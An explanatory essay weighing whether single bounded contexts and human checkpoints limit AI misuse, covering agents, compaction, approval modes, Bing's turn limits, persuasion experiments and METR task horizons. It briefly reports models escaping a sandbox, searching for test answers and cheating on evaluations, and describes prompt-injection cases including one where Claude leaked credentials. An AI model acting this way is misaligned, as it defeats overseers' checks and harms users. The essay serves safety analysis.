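# Single contexts and human supervision as safeguards against AI misuse

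## What contexts, tools and human checkpoints are

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, as do newer products that write software, search the web or handle email. The same abilities can help someone commit fraud or break into a computer network. Misuse here means a person directing a model to do harm, as distinct from a model doing harm that nobody asked for.

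Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse some requests and by scanning traffic for suspicious ones. The way people run a model can also be a safeguard. The argument is that a model can do little harm on its own if it works on a limited amount of text and a person has to approve what it does. Both conditions depend on technical arrangements that vary a lot between products.

### What a model works from

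A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its context, which is all the text it can take into account at that moment. The context holds the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and usually also a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product) and the contents of any files the user has attached.

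The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that one context can hold. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* calls it a "working memory" and separates it from the much larger body of text used in training. The page gives sizes of 1 million tokens for the larger recent Claude models and 200,000 for others. The limit covers output as well as input. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also counts the tokens that some models use for reasoning before they answer.

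Once the model has finished a reply, it keeps nothing. Its weights are unchanged, and the text is gone unless something outside the model has stored it. OpenAI describes each request that a developer's software sends to its models as "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer must by default send the full conversation history every time. A chat feels continuous because the app stores the transcript and resends all of it with each new message.

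Both companies will also store the transcript for the developer. OpenAI's version gives a conversation a lasting identifier, so software can resume it on another day or device. Anthropic's version, still in beta, deletes a conversation within an hour of its last use. In both cases the transcript is stored outside the model, which has to process the old text again to use it. OpenAI bills for those earlier tokens as input each time.

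### One task in three set-ups

A bookkeeper might have forty scanned receipts, all with names like "scan 17". The bookkeeper wants each file renamed by date and shop, and then a short report emailed to an accountant.

In a plain chat, the bookkeeper uploads the scans and gets back forty suggested names and a draft email. The chat has one context, which begins with the system prompt and the first message, grows with every exchange, and stops when the bookkeeper leaves the conversation. If the bookkeeper reopens it a week later, the app sends the transcript again and the context resumes. A new conversation starts without the earlier exchanges. The bookkeeper still has to rename the files and send the email by hand.

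A tool call is a model's request for a program to act, such as by running code or sending a message. Anthropic's *Glossary* states that without tools "Claude can only respond with text". Even with tools, the model itself only writes text, but some of that text takes a fixed form that names a tool and gives the details, such as which file to rename and its new name. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness" in Anthropic's terminology), reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the context. It then calls the model again to compute its next output from the updated context. The scaffold repeats this process and stores the results.

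With tools, the receipts take forty calls to rename files, forty confirmations and one call to send the email. All of this fits in one context, which begins and ends where the plain chat's did, though much of its text now comes from programs. The bookkeeper can undo a bad file name but not a sent email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

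An agent is a model run in a scaffold with tools so that it can pursue a task over many steps. The line between a chat with tools and an agent is blurry, and depends mostly on how much work the model does before a person next types something. Anthropic acknowledges in the same study that there is no agreed definition, and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives a shorter definition, "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides its coding agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which the agent repeats until the task is complete.

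Suppose the bookkeeper's firm does the same job every month for eight clients, each with several hundred receipts. The bookkeeper types one instruction and the agent starts. Each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic post that VentureBeat quoted, so the scaffold loads persistent memory, which consists of notes or files kept outside the model for use in later contexts. Here the notes hold the firm's naming rule and the accountant's address. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model create, change and delete such files itself. Claude Code has a similar feature, and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to its notes at the start of every session.

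The agent then gives each client's folder to a sub-agent, a separate model instance that has its own context and handles part of another instance's task. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, that context contains the sub-agent's own system prompt, a task message written by the main agent, the project's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. It doesn't include the main agent's conversation or tool results. Only the sub-agent's final message returns to the main agent. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A sub-agent renaming one client's receipts may therefore have nothing in its context about the other seven clients or the email. An exception is what Anthropic calls a fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far.

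### Compaction

Long jobs can fill a context window before they finish. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the steps. When the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens unless the developer sets another), the model summarizes the conversation so far. The default instruction asks for anything that would help the work continue, including its current state and the next steps. The system then drops the earlier messages, and the model continues from the summary.

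When Claude Code summarizes a long conversation, it reloads files of standing instructions and the agent's saved notes from disk, but Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may be lost. If the bookkeeper mentioned early on that one client's figures should stay out of the email, that request lasts only if the summary includes it.

Compaction is also the reason to distinguish a "session" from a "context". A session is one continuous run of work or conversation, and it may outlast a single context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs agents on the company's own servers. The service keeps the session as a log of everything that happened, stored outside both the model and the scaffold. The scaffold can fetch any part of the log and put it back into the context. Compaction permanently removes old messages if nobody has stored them.

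If the main agent compacts once during the monthly job, the contexts divide up as follows.

| Context | What it begins with | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent, before compaction | The bookkeeper's instruction and last month's notes | When the summary replaces the older messages |
| Main agent, after compaction | The summary, with standing instructions and notes loaded again | When the agent has sent the email and updated its notes |
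| Each of the eight sub-agents | A task message from the main agent | When its final message goes back |
| Next month's main agent | A new instruction and the updated notes | At its own first compaction, or when the job is done |

The first three rows are from one session and contain ten contexts in total. The fourth row is a new session, connected to the earlier one only by the notes.

### Where harm can come from

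Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, sorts the security risks of agents by whether the harm starts with the user, the model or an outsider.

An example of user misuse would be the bookkeeper telling the agent to change the dates on receipts to deceive the tax office. Anthropic's category covers intentional harm like this and also carelessness, such as a user running a destructive command without understanding it.

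A model can misbehave even when the user means no harm. A bookkeeper might ask an agent to rename some files, for example, and the agent might also delete a dozen that look like duplicates. Anthropic has seen misbehaviour in its own models, including one Claude model that escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) to finish a task and another that searched a project's past versions for the answers to a coding test.

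An external attacker manipulates the agent through the material it reads. One of the scanned receipts might contain a line of text instructing the model to send the whole folder to a stranger. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because the receipt's text enters the same context as the bookkeeper's instructions.

The categories can be hard to tell apart from inside a context. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send out the employee's login credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, as in misuse, but someone else was behind the harm, and Anthropic counts the case as prompt injection.

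The post describes two ways to limit the damage from any of these: having a person supervise the agent, or setting access boundaries, which are technical limits on what the agent can reach.

### Who "the human" might be

Engineers don't always specify which human they mean by a "human in the loop." The phrase could refer to at least four people or bodies, which differ in what they can see and what they can stop.

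The user gives the instructions, and is normally the one whose screen shows any request for approval. In the example this is the bookkeeper.

Often an organisation, here the bookkeeping firm, deploys the model for its users. It chooses the tools and can set some of the rules. In Claude Code, for example, an IT department can use what Anthropic calls managed settings to enforce rules across the organisation that individual users cannot override. A freelancer who writes a scaffold at home is both user and deployer, so this second layer of control is absent.

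The company that provides the model trains it, runs it on its servers and can check the requests that pass through, but it sees only part of how customers use the model. Anthropic, for example, reports that it cannot reliably group its business customers' separate requests into sessions. It also reports that a customer may have people review an agent's work at a later stage, where Anthropic cannot observe them.

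The last group is third parties affected by the action, here the accountant who receives the email or a client whose receipts the agent is handling. They may have the most to lose from a bad action. None of the three set-ups includes a pause to consult them, and they may first hear of the action when the email arrives.

### Approving steps, approving plans and watching

A human checkpoint is a point at which work stops until a person approves it. The people who build and configure an agent decide how many checkpoints it has. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not follow from an agent's capability. In Claude Code, for example, the same model can run under several forms of supervision, and the user can switch between them mid-session.

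In the closest form of supervision, a person approves each step. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Each stop is a permission prompt, a human checkpoint before a single action. With one prompt per action, the forty receipts and the email would require forty-one prompts, enough to raise concern about approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with approving many requests.

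With plan approval, the user decides before the work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it can't edit anything until the user accepts. The bookkeeper would see the forty new names and the intended recipient together, and answer once. That answer covers what the agent proposes to do. When accepting the plan, the user also chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent proceed without that review.

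In the third form of supervision, a person watches the agent and can interrupt it, but there is no checkpoint. The agent keeps working unless the person steps in, whereas an agent that needs approval has to wait for it. Watching therefore depends on someone noticing a problem in time. Interrupting after the thirtieth of forty files still saves the last ten, but interrupting after an email has been sent is too late.

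Anthropic has recently moved its own products towards this last form. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it announced that from August 14 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, where a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It has since made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. The classifier can block an action, but it is not a human checkpoint, because no person approves anything. The user still gets approval prompts when a rule they wrote requires one, or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session and the agent cannot make progress.

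## The case for one bounded context and a human present

Removing human checkpoints matters only if they were preventing something. There is an argument that they do, provided the model also works from a limited amount of text. It has four premises:

1. Serious autonomous harm needs a long chain of actions.
2. A model held to one bounded context cannot carry such a chain.
3. A person at checkpoints stops the harmful steps.
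4. These limits hold in real deployment.

If all four are true, autonomous harm stays small. Autonomous harm is harm that a model carries out mostly by itself once a person has set the goal. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter is misusing it, but this isn't autonomous harm because the fraudster still does nearly all the work.

Now suppose the fraudster wants a model to cheat several hundred pensioners. The model would have to find people to contact, win their trust over weeks, tell each of them a consistent story and arrange the payments. Most of these actions depend on how earlier ones turned out, so the model needs a record of what has happened.

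A bounded context limits the model's record of which pensioner believed which story. The argument requires the context to be short and isolated from others, with no compaction, persistent memory or sub-agents. When the context ends, the model loses the record. The fraudster can copy the details into a new conversation, but has to do that work by hand unless software does it.

The premise that a single bounded context limits misuse is plausible for a chat of a few dozen exchanges, but much less so for the largest context windows now on sale. If each tool call and its result took 500 tokens, a window of 1 million tokens would hold 2,000 calls with their results, which is enough to carry out a good deal of fraud.

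Checkpoints are effective because they are repeated. If a reviewer catches each harmful step with probability *c*, independently of the others, a chain of *n* harmful steps gets through with probability (1 − *c*)^*n*. With a reviewer who catches only half of them, a chain of ten gets through about once in a thousand attempts. Most of that protection depends on the steps being caught independently. A reviewer who mistakes the first fraudulent message to a pensioner for ordinary customer service will probably misjudge the next nine too, and then the whole chain might get through nearly half the time. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer wants to stop the fraud, and it takes evidence to establish how often real reviewers notice harmful steps.

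The last premise is that companies and users will keep contexts short and checkpoints switched on, even when the work would go faster without them.

Bounding the context and requiring a human reviewer limit the speed, scale and persistence of a model's work. A person who approves one action every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, however fast the model is. Approving ten times as many takes ten reviewers. The work also stops when the context ends or the reviewer goes home, and somebody has to restart it.

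These safeguards don't make harm impossible. A fraudster can still use one chat to cheat one pensioner. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) makes a similarly modest case for restrictions in general. It describes a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires the capabilities for a misuse and carries it out, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. Restricting capabilities, at the start of the chain, can reduce the scope and scale of the harm even where it doesn't prevent it. The paper also warns of a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", because a restriction may hinder legitimate users more than criminals. The forty-one permission prompts, for example, hinder the honest bookkeeper.

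### Tool AI and bounded services

The idea of keeping a capable system safe by not letting it act is older than today's chatbots. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would not recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. One objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

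Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky then wrote out the two kinds of system as instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool's next instruction is to summarise the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of the action and what the alternatives are. The agent's is "Execute Action A." Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate calculating from executing, and that a general AI in tool mode would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe than an AGI running in agent mode". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, in Karnofsky's usage a computer vastly more intelligent than humans.)

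Language models fit this description rather well. Without a scaffold to carry out its tool calls, a model is close to Karnofsky's tool.

But Karnofsky was worried about AI that causes harm nobody asked for, by deceiving its users or pursuing goals of its own. In cases of misuse, the person reading the tool's advice means harm and will gladly execute Action A. Karnofsky also didn't expect review to stay fixed. A tool that proposed collecting more data could, over time, skip specific steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. Claude Code's move from Manual mode towards auto mode roughly follows that path.

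Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to this proposal by arguing that tools will lose out to agents, partly because agents are faster. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of each decision.

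The same rule explains why the pressure grows as models improve. If the bookkeeper takes five seconds to approve a file name and the agent takes five seconds to produce it, dropping the approval would double the speed. If a better model produces the name in half a second, dropping the approval makes the job eleven times as fast.

Branwen's other main argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and what to try next will learn more from the same resources than one that only answers questions. An agent can also match any tool by taking no actions, so in principle it never does worse. The essay *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a planning tool has to make the best use of its owner's resources, which include the AI itself.

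Branwen also doubts the human check. People check less as they come to trust a tool, and they lose the skill to check. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Most of this bears on whether people will keep the limits in place, and much less of it shows that the limits fail where they are in force. Branwen allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there". The essay mentions only briefly that even a safe, successfully boxed tool can be misused, but that is the more direct problem for the argument for the limits.

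Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed limiting AI systems by task. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a particular job, and described agents as just one "class of service-providing products". Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises a service as delivering "bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation service, one of Drexler's examples, might translate better than any human and know a great deal about the world, and still do nothing except translate.

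This comes closer to the argument about contexts, and Drexler holds that restricting resources and information at a system's boundaries constrains what it can do. But a short context is a different kind of boundary. A chatbot with a short context will still translate a letter, write a program or discuss chemistry, so its task is hardly bounded. Drexler was also more hopeful than Branwen about human oversight, arguing that effective oversight could be a source of value and need not be an impediment. Still, Drexler did not think the services were safe in everyone's hands, and the report lists among the risks that they "could empower bad actors".

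### Bing Chat's turn limits

In February 2023 Microsoft tried something close to a bounded context with the public. It had just added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, for a limited group of testers in more than 169 countries. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone".

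According to DeepLearning.AI's *Bing Unbound*, Bing's chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and insisted that the reporter and their spouse did not love each other.

Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it responded by limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft expected few people to mind, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

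Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash against the limits on social media. Within days, Microsoft had raised them and said it intended to bring back longer chats. It also worked on the problem behind the limits. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* explains that the model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions, and that Microsoft introduced tags to mark who had said what. Microsoft then raised the limit to 20 turns per session in March and, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, to 30 on 1 June. It later renamed its chatbots Copilot, and on 2 April 2024 it removed the limits for business customers with a Copilot for Microsoft 365 licence (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* still listed 30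 turns per chat for business users without that subscription.

| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023, at first | 5 | 50 |
| February 2023, days later | 6 | 60 |
| March 2023 | 20 | 200 |
| June 2023 | 30 | 300 |
| April 2024, licensed business customers | No limit | No limit |

Microsoft imposed the limits because its model misbehaved, and could relax them as the model improved. A limit meant to stop misuse would still be needed as models improved, because a better model is also more useful to a criminal. But the commercial pressure to relax it would be just as strong, and Microsoft multiplied its session limit by six in a little over three months.

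The caps were also weaker than they look. Each 2023 daily limit in the table was ten times the session limit, so a determined user could have ten full conversations a day and paste text from one into the next.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Keeping conversations short may also help a model keep refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might respond to a first mention of suicide by pointing to a hotline, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

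These users were in danger themselves and were not using the model to harm others. But the same weakness would help someone who was, because a model that refuses early in a long conversation may comply later.

OpenAI has since reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which describes a new test made up of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. The test concerned suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't show that refusals in other areas hold up equally well.

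In a further update in May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases, but by only 16% in cases of harm to others, which are closer to misuse. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after, so it is hard to tell how often the newer models still fail.

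The same update dealt with a problem that short conversations make worse. Someone may show signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make a related request in another, where it looks harmless. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. With these changes, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in harm-to-others cases and 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

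Safeguards weaken as a context gets longer. Short, separate contexts avoid this, but they also hide the history that would make a request look suspicious. OpenAI's remedy is to pass some information between contexts. For now, this covers only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

### Harm from a single answer

The premise that serious harm needs a long chain of actions is weak for dangerous information. If someone asks how to make a toxin, the model's whole contribution may be one answer. That takes very little context and no tool calls, so it neither reaches the length limit nor triggers a permission prompt.

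Misuse still takes a chain of steps, but a person carries out the remaining ones. Anderljung and Hazell use AI-designed toxins as one of their main examples, and point out that a design is a problem only if somebody can then produce and distribute the substance. They note that much of the export control connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals and their precursors rather than information. The difficulty of the remaining steps protects the public, but the limits on the model do not create that difficulty.

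A defender of the argument could correctly reply that this harm isn't, strictly speaking, autonomous. But then the claim that "autonomous harm stays small" is compatible with a very large harm, as long as a person did the physical work. Handling such cases requires refusals, filters and checks on who the users are, even if every context is tiny.

A limit on context, however, does almost nothing to stop bulk work made up of small, independent pieces, such as phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords, for example). Each email fits easily in one short context and need not depend on the others. Anderljung and Hazell put the price of 750 words from one of OpenAI's models at $0.002 in 2023. At that rate, the text of 100,000 emails of 150 words each would have cost about $40. Requiring human approval is a much stronger limit, because a person who spent ten seconds on each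 email would need about 35 working days to approve them all.

### Persuasion in one conversation

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a model can have most of its persuasive effect in a single sitting, even though people usually change their minds slowly.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated it again. In the main experiment, conversations meant to persuade had a median of six turns and lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers measured each effect against a conversation on a neutral topic.

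| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

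The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of turns hardly changed, but checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

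This partly supports the idea that a human checkpoint limits harm. A campaign worker who had to read and approve each message before sending it would probably slow the AI to roughly human speed. Even then, the AI would be about as persuasive as a champion debater with sixteen hours of paid preparation, and a campaign could run many conversations at once if it hired enough reviewers.

In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. These conversations had a median of five turns, so the typical one would have fitted within Bing's original limit.

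The other experiment tested persistence more directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

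Velez and colleagues treated the answers as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month and estimated that the single open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1, with a margin of error that includes zero. On a broader scale of three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

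Part of the explanation is that openings were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But rarity can't fully explain the weaker effect. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive the covert arguments, and it was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People with more predicted openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat, and came in the middle of a conversation about something else.

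The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the full group, but still less than a third of the open effect. The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give.

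The premise about long chains looks wrong for persuasion, since one bounded conversation had far more effect than two months of persistent effort. The only person sure to read each message was the target of the model's persuasion, and so a poor choice of supervisor.

These results offer some reassurance, though for reasons outside the argument. A campaign must first get people into a persuasive conversation, and most people don't go looking for one. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Covert persuasion also led participants to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

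### Which harms the argument covers

The argument is strongest for harms that require the model itself to act many times, with each action building on earlier results. The fraud against several hundred pensioners is one example, and a long intrusion into a company's network would be another. A short context interrupts the work, and an honest, attentive reviewer gets many chances to notice it. For bulk phishing, only the checkpoints help, and only if someone actually looks at each message.

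The case for a single bounded context and a human present doesn't cover dangerous information that fits in one answer, persuasion of someone already in the conversation, or small frauds that the user supervises. If a bookkeeper wants false dates on forty receipts, all forty fit in one context, and the bookkeeper will approve every change.

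## How work done in many short contexts adds up

In early 2023 it was reasonable to think that a model limited to one context could not carry out a long chain of actions. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gives 4,096 tokens as an example of a model's context limit. At 500 tokens per tool call, as in the earlier example, that context could hold eight calls.

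Context windows have become much larger since then. But the premise would be doubtful even if they hadn't, because software can join many small contexts into one long piece of work.

### Larger windows

From mid-2023, the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year, according to the research group Epoch AI. At the start of that period, Google's PaLM 2-M had a window of 8,000 tokens and the larger version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had one of 32,000. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 1 million in early 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 reached 10 million in 2025 (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, *Context Rot*, 2025).

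Context windows seem to have grown more slowly since then, and the largest Claude windows are no bigger than Gemini 1.5 Pro's was. But long contexts have become cheaper to use. In March 2026 the developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had stopped charging extra for them on two of its models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still cost more above 272,000 tokens.

How much work fits in a context window depends on the kind of work. A million tokens can hold 2,000 short tool calls, but Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that they cover at most half an hour of computer use if the agent records its work as screenshots. Ten million would cover about six hours.

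Models also use long contexts less well than short ones. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, found that GPT-5's performance fell as its inputs grew, especially on tasks that required it to use more of the text. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on a task that involved comparing pairs of entries in a list of 32,000 tokens, which is about an eighth of its context window.

### Longer tasks

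METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

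To get these figures, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model on the same tasks in a scaffold and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists results from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon |
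| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

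The 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days. If that continued after April, the best models would have reached roughly 60 hours by December 2026, but this is a rough guess from an uncertain starting point.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

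Newer models have also cheated on the tests without being asked to. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

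Even by the lower estimates, the best models succeed about half the time on technical tasks that would take a professional a full working day, which counts against the premise. These runs show that a model supported by ordinary software can carry out a long chain of dependent steps. They don't show how much of that work fits in a single context, because some of the scaffolds METR uses, such as Claude Code, compact the context when it fills up.

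METR's horizon also doesn't reflect the total amount of work a model can do when that work divides easily. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times under its definition, because many people or model calls could share them. A model with a one-hour horizon could do a great deal of this work.

### A small processor with an unlimited tape

A computer's processor holds very little information at any moment. It can still run long programs by repeatedly reading an instruction from memory and changing a small part of the memory. Alan Turing described an idealised version, now called a Turing machine, which follows fixed rules to read and write one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any computer program, given enough tape and time. One of the smallest known has 15 internal states and two symbols.

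Schuurmans showed that a language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B with its weights unchanged, could replace the processor in this machine. A simple program fetched a prompt from an external memory and gave it to the model. The model's answer specified what to write, which way to move along the tape and which prompt to use next. The program saved these values in the memory and fetched the next prompt.

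The context stayed tiny throughout, and the model could encounter only 29 different situations. Schuurmans tested all of them, and the model answered correctly each time. Schuurmans had set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so those 29 tests were enough to prove that it would simulate the machine correctly for any number of steps.

The result partly supports the premise. Without the external memory, a model that always gives the same answer to the same bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine cannot perform some computations, however long it runs. The limit therefore holds if the context is completely isolated, but it disappears once something outside the model keeps a record between calls. That record could be a database, a person's notes or even changes the model makes to other people's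 computers.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) points out a weakness in this result, its reliance on external programs to pass text between the model and the memory, and establishes universality without an external memory.

In practice, reliability and cost matter more than universality. Schuurmans called Flan-U-PaLM's behaviour "brittle" and had to word the prompts carefully. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

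The method is also very slow, because each call to the model handles only one symbol on the tape. At one call per second, a billion steps would take nearly 32 years, while an ordinary processor performs a billion simple operations in about a second. Somebody still has to write the program. A printed table with 29 entries could do the model's part equally well, so the proof is not evidence that a model could plan a fraud.

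### Factored cognition

The practical question is whether many small pieces of thinking can add up to useful work with a reasonable amount of resources. AI safety researchers asked the same question about people before language models were good enough to try it.

Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, imagined a person with only a short time to answer a hard question. The person could pass parts of it to assistants, who could divide their parts further, until each piece was easy. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied this idea under the name "factored cognition". In one of its experiments, programmers took turns working on a maths problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person.

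Christiano wanted to make AI safer. If a difficult judgement could be divided into many easy ones, people might be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But this success would be a problem for the argument about bounded contexts, because the better the division works, the less a limit on each context restricts what many contexts can do together.

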